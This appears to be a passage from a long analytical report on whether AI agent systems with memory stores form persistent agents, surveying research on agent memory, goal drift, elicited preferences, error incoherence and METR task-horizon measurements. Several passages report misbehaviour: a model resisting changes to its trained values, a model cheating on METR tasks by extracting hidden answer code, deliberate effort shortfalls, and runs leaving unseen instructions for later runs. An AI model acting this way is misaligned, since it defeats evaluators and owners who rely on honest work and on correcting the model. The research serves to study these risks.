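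U can change as well. A system might save an instruction for later runs to check the date of every price before recording it, which would change how it makes future notes. *Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes five tiers of autonomy in learning. In the first, fixed rules determine what a system saves and when, and in the second the system makes these choices itself while people still set the tasks. The paper places products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex in the first tier, with early signs of the second. A system does not set its own research goals until the fifth tier, so by this account it can have considerable control over its memory before it has any control over its aims.

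### Assistants that are always on

OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, became popular in early 2026. Users install it on their own computer, connect it to a language model they choose, and send it messages through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It keeps its instructions and memories in text files on that computer. A timer called the "heartbeat" starts the model at regular intervals to check whether anything on a checklist needs doing.

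Suppose the owner of a cargo-bike shop tells such an assistant to check five competitors' prices every Monday and report any changes. On Monday morning, the timer starts a run. The harness loads the instruction and last week's prices into an empty context window, and the model visits the five websites and finds that one competitor has cut a price by €300. It sends the owner a message, saves the new prices and stops. The model runs for a few minutes and only the timer runs for the rest of the week, though the owner may get the impression that the assistant is watching the market the whole time.

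Drexler's table of assumptions contrasts continuous existence with starting up on demand. The shop's assistant starts up on demand, but a clock triggers it, and its standing instruction has no end date. Each run is a bounded task, but the deployment continues until somebody switches it off. Whether this gives the assistant a goal beyond its tasks is a separate question. If the harness also lets the model edit the checklist, one run can leave instructions for the next, and the owner may not know about them.

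An assistant that keeps files for a year doesn't necessarily get better at its job, a point *Continual Learning Exam* makes about existing tests of "Claw-based" assistants. Stored state lets such an assistant continue its work, but finding out whether it learns would require tracking its performance over a series of related tasks.

### How well memory works in tests

The older tests check whether a system can find information in a long history. *Memanto* (2026) describes LongMemEval as a set of 500 questions in six categories about conversations that can run to hundreds of sessions. Some are about a preference the user once mentioned, and others are about a fact that has since changed. MemoryAgentBench feeds long texts to a system piece by piece. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), it tests accurate retrieval, learning during use, long-range understanding, and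 selective forgetting.

Such tests have become harder to interpret as context windows have grown. If the whole history fits in the window, the system hardly needs a memory store, and *Memanto* reports that scores increasingly reflect the model's reasoning rather than the design of its memory. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *LongMemEval-V2* by using very long histories. Each contains records of up to about 500 runs, or 115 million tokens, in which AI agents worked on websites such as an online shop and an office help desk. The researchers wrote 451 questions about what an employee would have learned from the same work, including where a button is, what happens after a certain click, and which mistakes keep recurring.

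Each memory system processed the runs one by one, then received a question and returned the passages it selected as relevant. The same small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote every answer, so differences in the scores came from the memory systems. Without any history, the model answered only 1.3% of questions correctly, partly because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of four leading models had answered wrongly. The best standard retrieval method reached 48.5%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, searching the runs as ordinary files, reached 69.3%, and a version with instructions and tools for searching the runs reached 72.5%. That version took around two minutes per question, while standard retrieval took a fraction of a second.

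Finding a fact is only useful if the system then acts on it. MemoryArena tests whether systems do this by giving them linked tasks, such as planning a trip under constraints that came up in an earlier session. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo, an older test about conversations, fall to between 40% and 60% on MemoryArena. Some of that drop may not be due to memory, because browsing the web and planning are harder than answering questions.

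Mishra and Mishra (2026) isolated the effect of memory better in *When Does Memory Help?*. They built simulated jobs in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, a customer and the agent might agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the customer asks for the refund without naming the amount, so the agent can succeed only if it still has the figure. In the hardest version, they change the amount between these sessions. A program checked that the answer appeared nowhere in the later session and that the agent's tools couldn't reveal it.

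Agents without memory failed every session that depended on earlier ones but completed 83% to 100% of the others. In the easiest version, every kind of memory raised success on the dependent sessions to between 55% and 100%. Their results diverged when facts changed. With embedding retrieval, success ranged from 30% to 95% across three agent models and three kinds of job, because the retrieval returned the old and the new amount together without marking which was current. With a summary that the software rewrote after each session, success ranged from 80% to 100%.

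In 55 sessions of the hardest version, retrieval gave the agent the correct new value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number is probably a little higher, because the automatic check sometimes missed values written in a different format, but agents clearly leave much correct memory unused. Mishra and Mishra, two independent researchers, used scripted customers and small samples for each condition, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Other researchers also regard outdated facts as a problem. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which a correct answer must combine information from several sessions and avoid memories that are no longer valid.

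Showing that a system gets better at a job through experience is harder still. *Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 tasks from professions such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and a system has to pass one to reach the next. The weights stay frozen, but the systems keep their notes and skills from task to task. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after a failure. These scores don't cleanly measure learning, because a system that lacks the skill for the first level also fails the other four. But they suggest that today's orchestrators are far from matching an employee who has done the job for a year.

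### Learning apart from acting

We can see an orchestrator with a memory store as a series of separate episodes. In each one, the same fixed model starts up, reads whatever notes it gets, does a job and stops. This is close to Drexler's view of AI systems in general, which separates learning from competence. He warned that if we assume competence always comes with learning, we will also assume that an intelligent system has to keep changing and might therefore become unstable.

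On this view the store is optional, and the owner can read, correct or empty it. Skill improves through the developer's training on pooled experience, which also makes errors rarer. Drexler reasons that if N copies are in use and the developer promptly corrects each new kind of error, any particular copy has at most a 1/N chance of being the one to run into it.

The opposing view is that the model and its store together form one continuing individual. Wu and colleagues aim for something like this when they write that good memory makes an agent "an experienced colleague". In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued more generally for this kind of view. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. Otto always carries the notebook, consults it without hesitation and trusts its contents, so they argued that it is part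 of his memory, just as brain tissue is part of other people's. If they are right, an orchestrator's memories can be part of the agent even though they are stored in a file.

The comparison fits some deployments better than others. An always-on assistant's harness loads its notes at every start, which is even more dependable than Otto reaching for his notebook. But Otto trusts his notes, while the agents in the refund experiment failed to act on nearly half of the correct values that retrieval returned.

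The filing-cabinet view also has a weakness, because people may never read a store even if they can. The longest histories in the website test contain about 115 million tokens. Assuming three quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,750 hours to read one history, or almost three years of full-time work. The owner could ask another model to read it, but would then have to trust that model's summary.

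A store also weakens the separation that Drexler valued. The released weights are fixed, and the developer has tested them. But the deployed system changes whenever a run saves a note, and the next run uses that note without anyone testing the change. Mishra and Mishra measured one consequence by planting outdated records in the stores of their customer-support agents. When 30% of the records were outdated, the success rate of the worst-affected design, which combined a fact store with embedding retrieval, fell by 25 percentage points.

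Pooling experience across users can't replace this kind of memory either. It works for skills that every user needs, such as reading a French sales report, but the refund that one customer agreed to last Tuesday is private and useless to other users. Drexler argues convincingly that a car learning only from its own trips couldn't compete, but an assistant that handles one person's affairs has to learn some things from its own history.

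### Swapping the model and wiping the store

The two views predict different results when we change one part and keep the other. Swapping the model while keeping the store turns (θ, s) into (θ′, s). If the store carried the individual, the deployment should go on much as before.

The website test is close to this swap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini did the work recorded in the histories, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered the questions. With a good memory system, it answered most of them correctly, although it had never visited the sites. Knowledge of a workplace can therefore pass from one model to another as text, even between models from different companies.

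Conduct doesn't transfer as well. Mishra and Mishra kept the memory system constant and changed the agent model, though each model built up its own store. When agents received full transcripts of the earlier sessions, all three models in the main experiment handled every changed fact correctly. Claude Opus 4.8, added as a spot check on customer support, succeeded in only 75% of these cases. It quoted the agreed refund but declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval, saying that the only evidence for the amount was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company, paid every time. This was a small test, and Opus 4.8 may well have been right to be careful. But a shop that switched between these two models would keep its customer records while its handling of refunds changed.

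Wiping the store while keeping the model gives (θ, s₀), where s₀ is the state at installation. As the sessions without memory show, agents in this state can still do the work but have lost everything they agreed with the customer. A stronger model didn't help, since Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also scored zero without memory. We should expect the same of Drexler's expert who can no longer form memories.

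A wipe may be less complete than it looks. In early trials of the refund experiment, some agents paid the refund in the first session, although the customer had asked them to wait. The refund was then already in the shop's records in the later session, so these agents passed without remembering anything. Mishra and Mishra had to change their scoring to rule this out. Similarly, in the market study, an orchestrator that opens the user's calendar after a wipe will find an entry for the update and may start on it. Someone who wants a full reset has to check the accounts the system could write to, the tool descriptions it may have changed, and whether the developer has trained a newer version on its logs.

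The store holds the history and standing instructions, and the weights hold the skills and much of the character. An owner can replace either one, so neither the model nor the store is a continuing individual by itself. The deployment continues, much as a shop does under a new manager who inherits the customer files. It learns from its own experience, which is one of the features on Drexler's list, without modifying its weights or running continuously. It can do this only because somebody gave it a store.

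Owners will usually want to give an orchestrating model a memory. A fresh model without memory works well for a single market study, so Drexler's safeguard has no drawback there. But with that safeguard, the model fails at work that depends on earlier sessions. In the simplest customer-support tasks that Mishra and Mishra tested, a store of facts raised success on the dependent sessions from zero to 100% and added about two hundredths of a cent to the cost of a session.

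## Does it hold goals beyond the task it is given?

An owner can open a memory store and read what is in it, but a goal that training has put into the weights is harder to find because it isn't written in any file. Emptying the store wouldn't remove that goal.

Suppose the orchestrator recommends a particular German manufacturer in its cargo-bike study, although the figures in the study favour another one. If this wasn't a simple mistake, the recommendation could have come from:

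- An assigned goal, which stands in the prompt or in the deployment's standing instructions. The owner may have written "favour suppliers we already work with".
- A trained disposition, which is a tendency in the weights. It would show up in every run and for every user unless a prompt overrode it.
- An acquired goal, which forms during a run and persists afterwards. The model might have praised the manufacturer in an early draft, taken the draft as a reason to keep praising it, and saved a note that later runs follow.

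The model's weights stay fixed while it works, so a goal it acquires during one run can persist only if the model reads text about it in a later run or the developer retrains the model on the logs. An owner can delete that text, but someone has to notice a disposition in the weights before it can be trained out, and only the developer can do that training.

### Goals that come from the text

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue a love letter or a ransom note, depending on how the text begins. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that we should think of such a model as a simulator of characters rather than an agent, and that the characters can have goals even if the model has none.

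The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues made a similar argument about chatbots in 2023, using the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes-or-no questions, and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person who had picked an object at the start couldn't do that. The researchers suggested that the chatbot's character is just as unsettled, because many characters fit the conversation so far and each new sentence narrows them down.

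On this view, an orchestrator plays a diligent market analyst because its prompt calls for one, and the analyst's goal disappears when the context window ends. The goal can still cause harm while it lasts. Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a model playing a character who fears being switched off could do real damage if it had access to tools such as email.

In 2023, Drexler looked back on his report and reached much the same view. He wrote that language models show intelligence can arise without goals, but that, depending on the prompt, they readily play the role of AI systems with bounded goals or propose plans for world conquest. He found this "far from reassuring".

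The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini were more hopeful, arguing in 2023 that language agents are safer than earlier designs because they keep their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences. People can write down the goal they want the agent to have instead of trying to instill it with rewards, and they can read the agent's plan before it acts.

The argument works to the extent that those sentences explain what the agent does. The instructions for the market study cover comparing manufacturers, but not how thoroughly to check a sales figure or whether to play down a finding the user won't like. The model's training largely settles those questions. Role-play accounts have a similar problem. Developers train their models to play one character, the helpful assistant, for nearly every user. If that character appears in every run with the same leanings, it makes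 little practical difference to the owner whether we attribute them to the character or to the model.

### How firmly a model keeps an assigned goal

If goals come from the text, more text should be able to change them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having language models run a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, they told the model either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the model received a budget and traded shares, none of which served both goals.

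The researchers then put pressure on the model without telling it to change its goal. If the goal was low emissions, for example, the model read news about more profitable competitors and emails from worried pension trustees. The goal drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the goal falls compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

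When the prompt only stated the goal, models told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a reminder that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case and nearly eliminated it. The reminder had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models. Without it, they drifted further from the profit goal than the two weaker models.

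In a harder version, the model's instructions were to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. This resembles ordinary orchestration, in which a means to an end can take up most of a run. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to the right purchases in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. At worst, it kept a few shares it should have sold.

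Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the contents of the context window. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, the models mostly kept to their original goal. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift increased. So the models seem to have copied the pattern of their earlier replies, and distance from the instructions mattered less. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

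Newer models drift much less, but they can pick up drift from another model's transcript. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its transcript in their context window. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted the drift consistently across the trading experiments.

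Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, from maximizing profit for the first 15 quarters to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, whereas the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Those first two models come close to having an acquired goal, since they were pursuing something the current instructions no longer asked for. But the record of their earlier trades was still in the context window, and the experiment doesn't show that the goal would have survived without it.

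For an orchestrator, this makes the form of a handover important. Anthropic's subagents start with an empty context window and a task description, so they have no transcript to copy. An orchestrator that continues from another model's full record could pick up that model's drift along with its results. It is uncertain how strong the effect is in other kinds of work. In a second simulation, where the models decided the order in which to treat emergency room patients, most of them recovered after taking over. The models also faced only two goals, with a fairly clear right action at each step. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise found that goal-like cues could distract an agent even when they were irrelevant to its task, although working through instrumental goals did not distract it.

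A model can also keep its goal and pursue it half-heartedly. To measure this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieved with what its skills would have allowed:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{best result its skills allow}-\text{random result}}$$

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained random error, so a careful estimate required several measurements. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height, and used the result to simulate the tower it could have built. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's skill gives 18, and the model reaches 17.1.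 Its score is then (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.7.

Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then moved on after measuring each block once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that thoroughness is a fairly stable property of a model.

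Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal stated in the prompt, but they mention that the shortfall may have arisen because developers trained the models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. If so, the missing effort is a sign that a trained disposition competes with the assigned goal. The same disposition could lead an orchestrator to accept the first French sales figure it finds.

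### Preferences that nobody assigned

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such dispositions by asking models what they preferred. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders and several times over. Then they fitted a utility function to the answers, with some random variation around each value:

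$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that utility from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A function like this can fit well only if the choices are mostly consistent.

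Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' preferences were coherent, and more so in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a circular preference. Some preferences were ones no developer would want, and in some cases a model valued itself above humans. They concluded that value systems have already emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

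Other researchers have found that the answers depend heavily on how one asks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that choices can vary with the order of the options, the persona the model takes on and how the task is presented. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) points to similar work on how researchers elicit values, and to a gap between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in long ones. This makes it hard to predict an orchestrator's behaviour from short answers, because an orchestrator writes reports and seldom picks between A and B.

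Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the effect of order but not the other effects. Averaging also doesn't show that a model would act on its answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) addressed this second problem by requiring 20 models to do the tasks they chose. Goldstein, who had argued that language agents keep their goals in readable text, was one of the supervisors.

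Models chose a shorter version of a task over a longer one more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They preferred technical work to real estate work, and above almost everything else they preferred questions that led to the kind of text they wrote when left to themselves.

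Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But a preference doesn't have to involve a goal. A program that predicts text may just be continuing in the direction it was already likely to take. Several models also strongly favored whichever option came first or second, and the researchers had to filter out this bias statistically.

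Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate a model in other work. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. One version of the prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other offered one it had ranked low. Other language models compared the two texts without seeing the offers.

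The judges preferred the text with the attractive offer in 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because text written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. It seems a model can rank countries consistently when asked without writing a better essay to help the one it ranked first.

However, when winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse texts than when there was no sponsor, and won only 40.5% of the comparisons. The researchers had excluded outright refusals, and they chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The effect appeared to some degree in all four kinds of writing. This is better evidence of a disposition that affects unrelated work than any ranking of a model's preferences.

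In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues also found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent its developer from changing the values it had acquired in training, although no prompt told it to. Arike and colleagues, whose own experiments cover only assigned goals, take this as a sign that leading models may have intrinsic goals as well. Even if the model was acting out a familiar story about a machine that resists reprogramming, as someone who favours the role-play account could argue, the run would still be acting for the benefit of later runs with which it shares no memory, which Drexler's translation program has no reason to do.

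### Random errors and shared leanings

Studies so far mostly test whether a model has a tendency at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a model's failure comes from consistent tendencies and how much from chance. Mostly consistent failures may come from pursuing a wrong goal, while mostly random ones look more like industrial accidents.

The method is to run the same task many times and split the error into bias, which all runs share, and variance, which differs between them. Suppose a small town sold 100 cargo bikes, and two runs estimate 110 and 130. The squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. The average estimate is 120, so the squared bias is 20², or 400. Each estimate is 10 away from that average, so the variance is 100. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 100 / 500 = 0.2. It would be 0 if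 both runs had estimated 120, and 1 if they had estimated 80 and 120.

The tests covered science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. On all of the tests, errors became more random the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Hard questions could explain this, since they take longer and leave more room for guessing, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were still more random in attempts that took longer than the median, though those attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

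Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

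These findings are evidence against treating an orchestrator as a unified agent with a hidden aim. A system that makes a different mistake each time isn't making them in pursuit of a goal. Drift is also evidence against a hidden aim, because an agent that a few emails can divert from its goal would have trouble carrying out a secret plan over several months. Developers want to prevent drift, but Menon and colleagues point out that a model that can hold on to an assigned goal under pressure could also hold on to a bad one, and might be harder to correct.

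The incoherence result is only limited reassurance. The frontier models tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the training objectives suited the tasks well. They expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model towards the wrong objective. Their measure also covers only errors on the task. An orchestrator might make random mistakes in its sales figures and still favour the same manufacturer in every study.

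A consistent bias matters more when the same model does a lot of work. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. The same happens when many users run one model independently. Suppose two manufacturers are equally good, and a disposition makes the model recommend the first in 52% of studies instead of 50%. No single user could detect this. But over 100,000 studies, the first manufacturer gets about 2,000 more recommendations than it should, while chance alone would typically shift the total by about 160.

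None of those runs would need a memory store or know of the others. Drexler's safeguard of keeping copies unaware of each other's decisions works against a plan that the copies have to agree on, but not against a tendency that each copy already has, because they can all act on it without coordinating.

His other safeguard, using a competing system to criticise the output, may also be weaker than it seems. The models that Wang and colleagues tested came from ten providers but had similar preferences when choosing between questions (the median correlation between two models was about 0.79). If every model tends to avoid unwelcome truths, a second model may not flag the omission when the first leaves one out of the market study. But a shared disposition is easier to study in models with fixed weights than a habit is in humans, because a developer can run the same model thousands of times, vary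 one detail and count the results.

What a disposition is about also matters, because Drexler's unified agent would choose its actions for their effects on the world. Most dispositions that researchers have found concern the model's own conduct, such as skimping on measurements or avoiding awkward questions. These can make an orchestrator worse at its job in the same way every time, but they don't require it to work towards any state of the world after the run. A bias towards one manufacturer is closer to a goal, though it could still be a habit of phrasing picked up from advertisements in the training data.

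### What would show a goal that persists across unrelated tasks

Convincing evidence would have to rule out such habits. Suppose we suspect that a model wants a certain manufacturer to succeed. A test could go as follows:

1. Give the model tasks with little in common, such as a market study, a travel plan and a program for a warehouse. Each should contain some opportunity to help the manufacturer.
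2. Start every run with an empty context window and no memory store, and leave the goal out of the instructions.
3. Make helping costly, so that the model has to produce a worse travel plan to do it.
4. Change the wording and the character that the prompt asks the model to play. If the role-play account is right, the goal should change with the character.
5. Apply Kenton and colleagues' causal test by changing which action helps the manufacturer. A system with the goal should switch to the new action, while a habit should stay the same.

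The fifth step could also clarify the result about harmful causes. The models may have written worse essays to make the harmful cause less likely to win money, or because an unpleasant sentence in the prompt disrupted their writing. One could reverse the offer so that the sponsor funds the harmful cause unless the model's essay wins. A model trying to prevent the harm should then write better than usual, while one merely reacting to the sentence should still write worse.

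A goal could pass all five steps and still be weak, so the tester would also want to know how much of the task the model gives up for it. Looking inside the model might help too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* trains simple programs called probes to read information about the current goal from a model's internal activity. In principle, someone could use probes to look for an outcome that the model tracks across all tasks and prompts. The developer is best placed to do all this because it has the weights and sees many kinds of work. An owner who orders only market studies would have trouble telling a goal from a bad habit.

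## How far ahead does it plan?

A model that favours one cargo-bike manufacturer in every study may do so only out of habit. If it wrote a worse study today to help the manufacturer next year, it would be planning beyond its task. In a 2019 online discussion of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that every training technique at the time created systems that optimise over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to get very-long-term planning out of them.

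### Training stops when the task does

Shah's point is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. If a model takes T steps and receives a reward r after each, its total score for the attempt is

$$G = r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much. Nothing that happens after step T, the last step of the task, adds to the total reward, so training does not directly favor giving up reward during the task for something later.

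Shah thought people could still get long-term work done by connecting bounded services. One would think for an hour and write a plan, and another would carry out the next step. Together they would be generally intelligent, but he saw no reason for them to seek money or continued operation. Another participant asked what would stop the first service from writing a plan to cure cancer that included deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded that this could happen, but he thought dangerous subgoals would be easier to deal with in the plan than in the service itself, partly because people could read the plan first.

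An orchestrator writes the plan and carries it out in one loop, and it may start before anyone has read the plan. The plan is text, so an owner who wants to review it first can have the harness stop and wait for approval.

Shah could imagine one way to get a real long-term planner, through powerful reinforcement learning in an environment so complex that only a system that planned far ahead would do well. Developers have since done part of this. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Developers can increase T from minutes to hours or days, but they can't wait ten years to score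 one attempt.

This supports Shah's argument, which still has two gaps. A grader can score a ten-year business plan in a few minutes, so a short training task can teach a model to reason about the distant future. Training also rewards two models equally if they behave identically until step T, even if one of them cares about what happens afterwards. Carlsmith (2023) calls goals of this kind "beyond-episode goals". Training on bounded tasks therefore does little to encourage distant goals, but doesn't rule them out.

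### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.)
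2. The AI model, with tools and a harness, makes six separate attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the current version of METR's original paper, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The first four values below come from those estimates.

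| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The growth is too large to be explained by measurement error, but the individual values are imprecise. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the figures for recent models, and some fell by up to 20%. The choice of tasks also matters. The same model, GPT-5, had a horizon of 137 minutes on the old task set and 214 minutes on the new one.

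By May the tasks had become too easy for the models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model can do nearly every task in the set, the curve gives only a guess at where it would start to fail.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a month later, was hard to measure for a different reason. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the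 three estimates robust.

METR has since moved towards fewer and harder tests. In September, METR (2026) used only five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of philosophical arguments to rate. In November, it published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". Its tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work requires judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none useful.

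### A long task can still be bounded

A time horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It doesn't measure how far ahead a model looks or how long it could act alone, and METR notes that an AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Many small jobs also don't add up to a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. By the same reasoning, a market study of forty countries is hardly longer than a study of two if the orchestrator can give each country to a separate helper.

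METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. Like the week-long mathematical proof, this takes many linked steps but ends when the work is done.

Task length and the distance of the outcomes vary separately:

| | Success depends on the finished work | Success depends on what happens years later |
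|---|---|---|
| **Short task** | Translate a sentence | Choose a pension fund for a 30-year-old |
| **Long task** | Rewrite a large program in another language | Run a shop for the highest lifetime profit |

METR's tasks belong in the left-hand column, and its time horizon measures how far down that column a model can get. Drexler worries about the right-hand column, but not everything there is dangerous. The pension adviser has to think 35 years ahead, but the pension will grow or shrink whether or not the adviser is still running, so it gains nothing by staying in operation or acquiring money of its own. Those subgoals become useful when a system can affect the distant outcome by acting again later, as the shopkeeper can.

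The rise from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours is strong evidence that models can carry out longer pieces of work, at least in software. It removes one reason for dismissing the unified agent, namely that no system could keep a complicated project going. But it provides almost no evidence of whether a model cares how things turn out after the project. METR doesn't claim that it does, and its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 leaves the model's alignment out of the assessment.

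### The arithmetic of reliability

A model with far-reaching aims would also need to carry out long plans reliably, and a 50% chance of success is not much to build on. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out other success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human time. Its chance of getting through a task of length t is then

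$$S(t)=0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and T₅₀ is the half-life. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why it can't do a two-day task by doing a one-day task twice.

Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 × T₅₀. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T₅₀.

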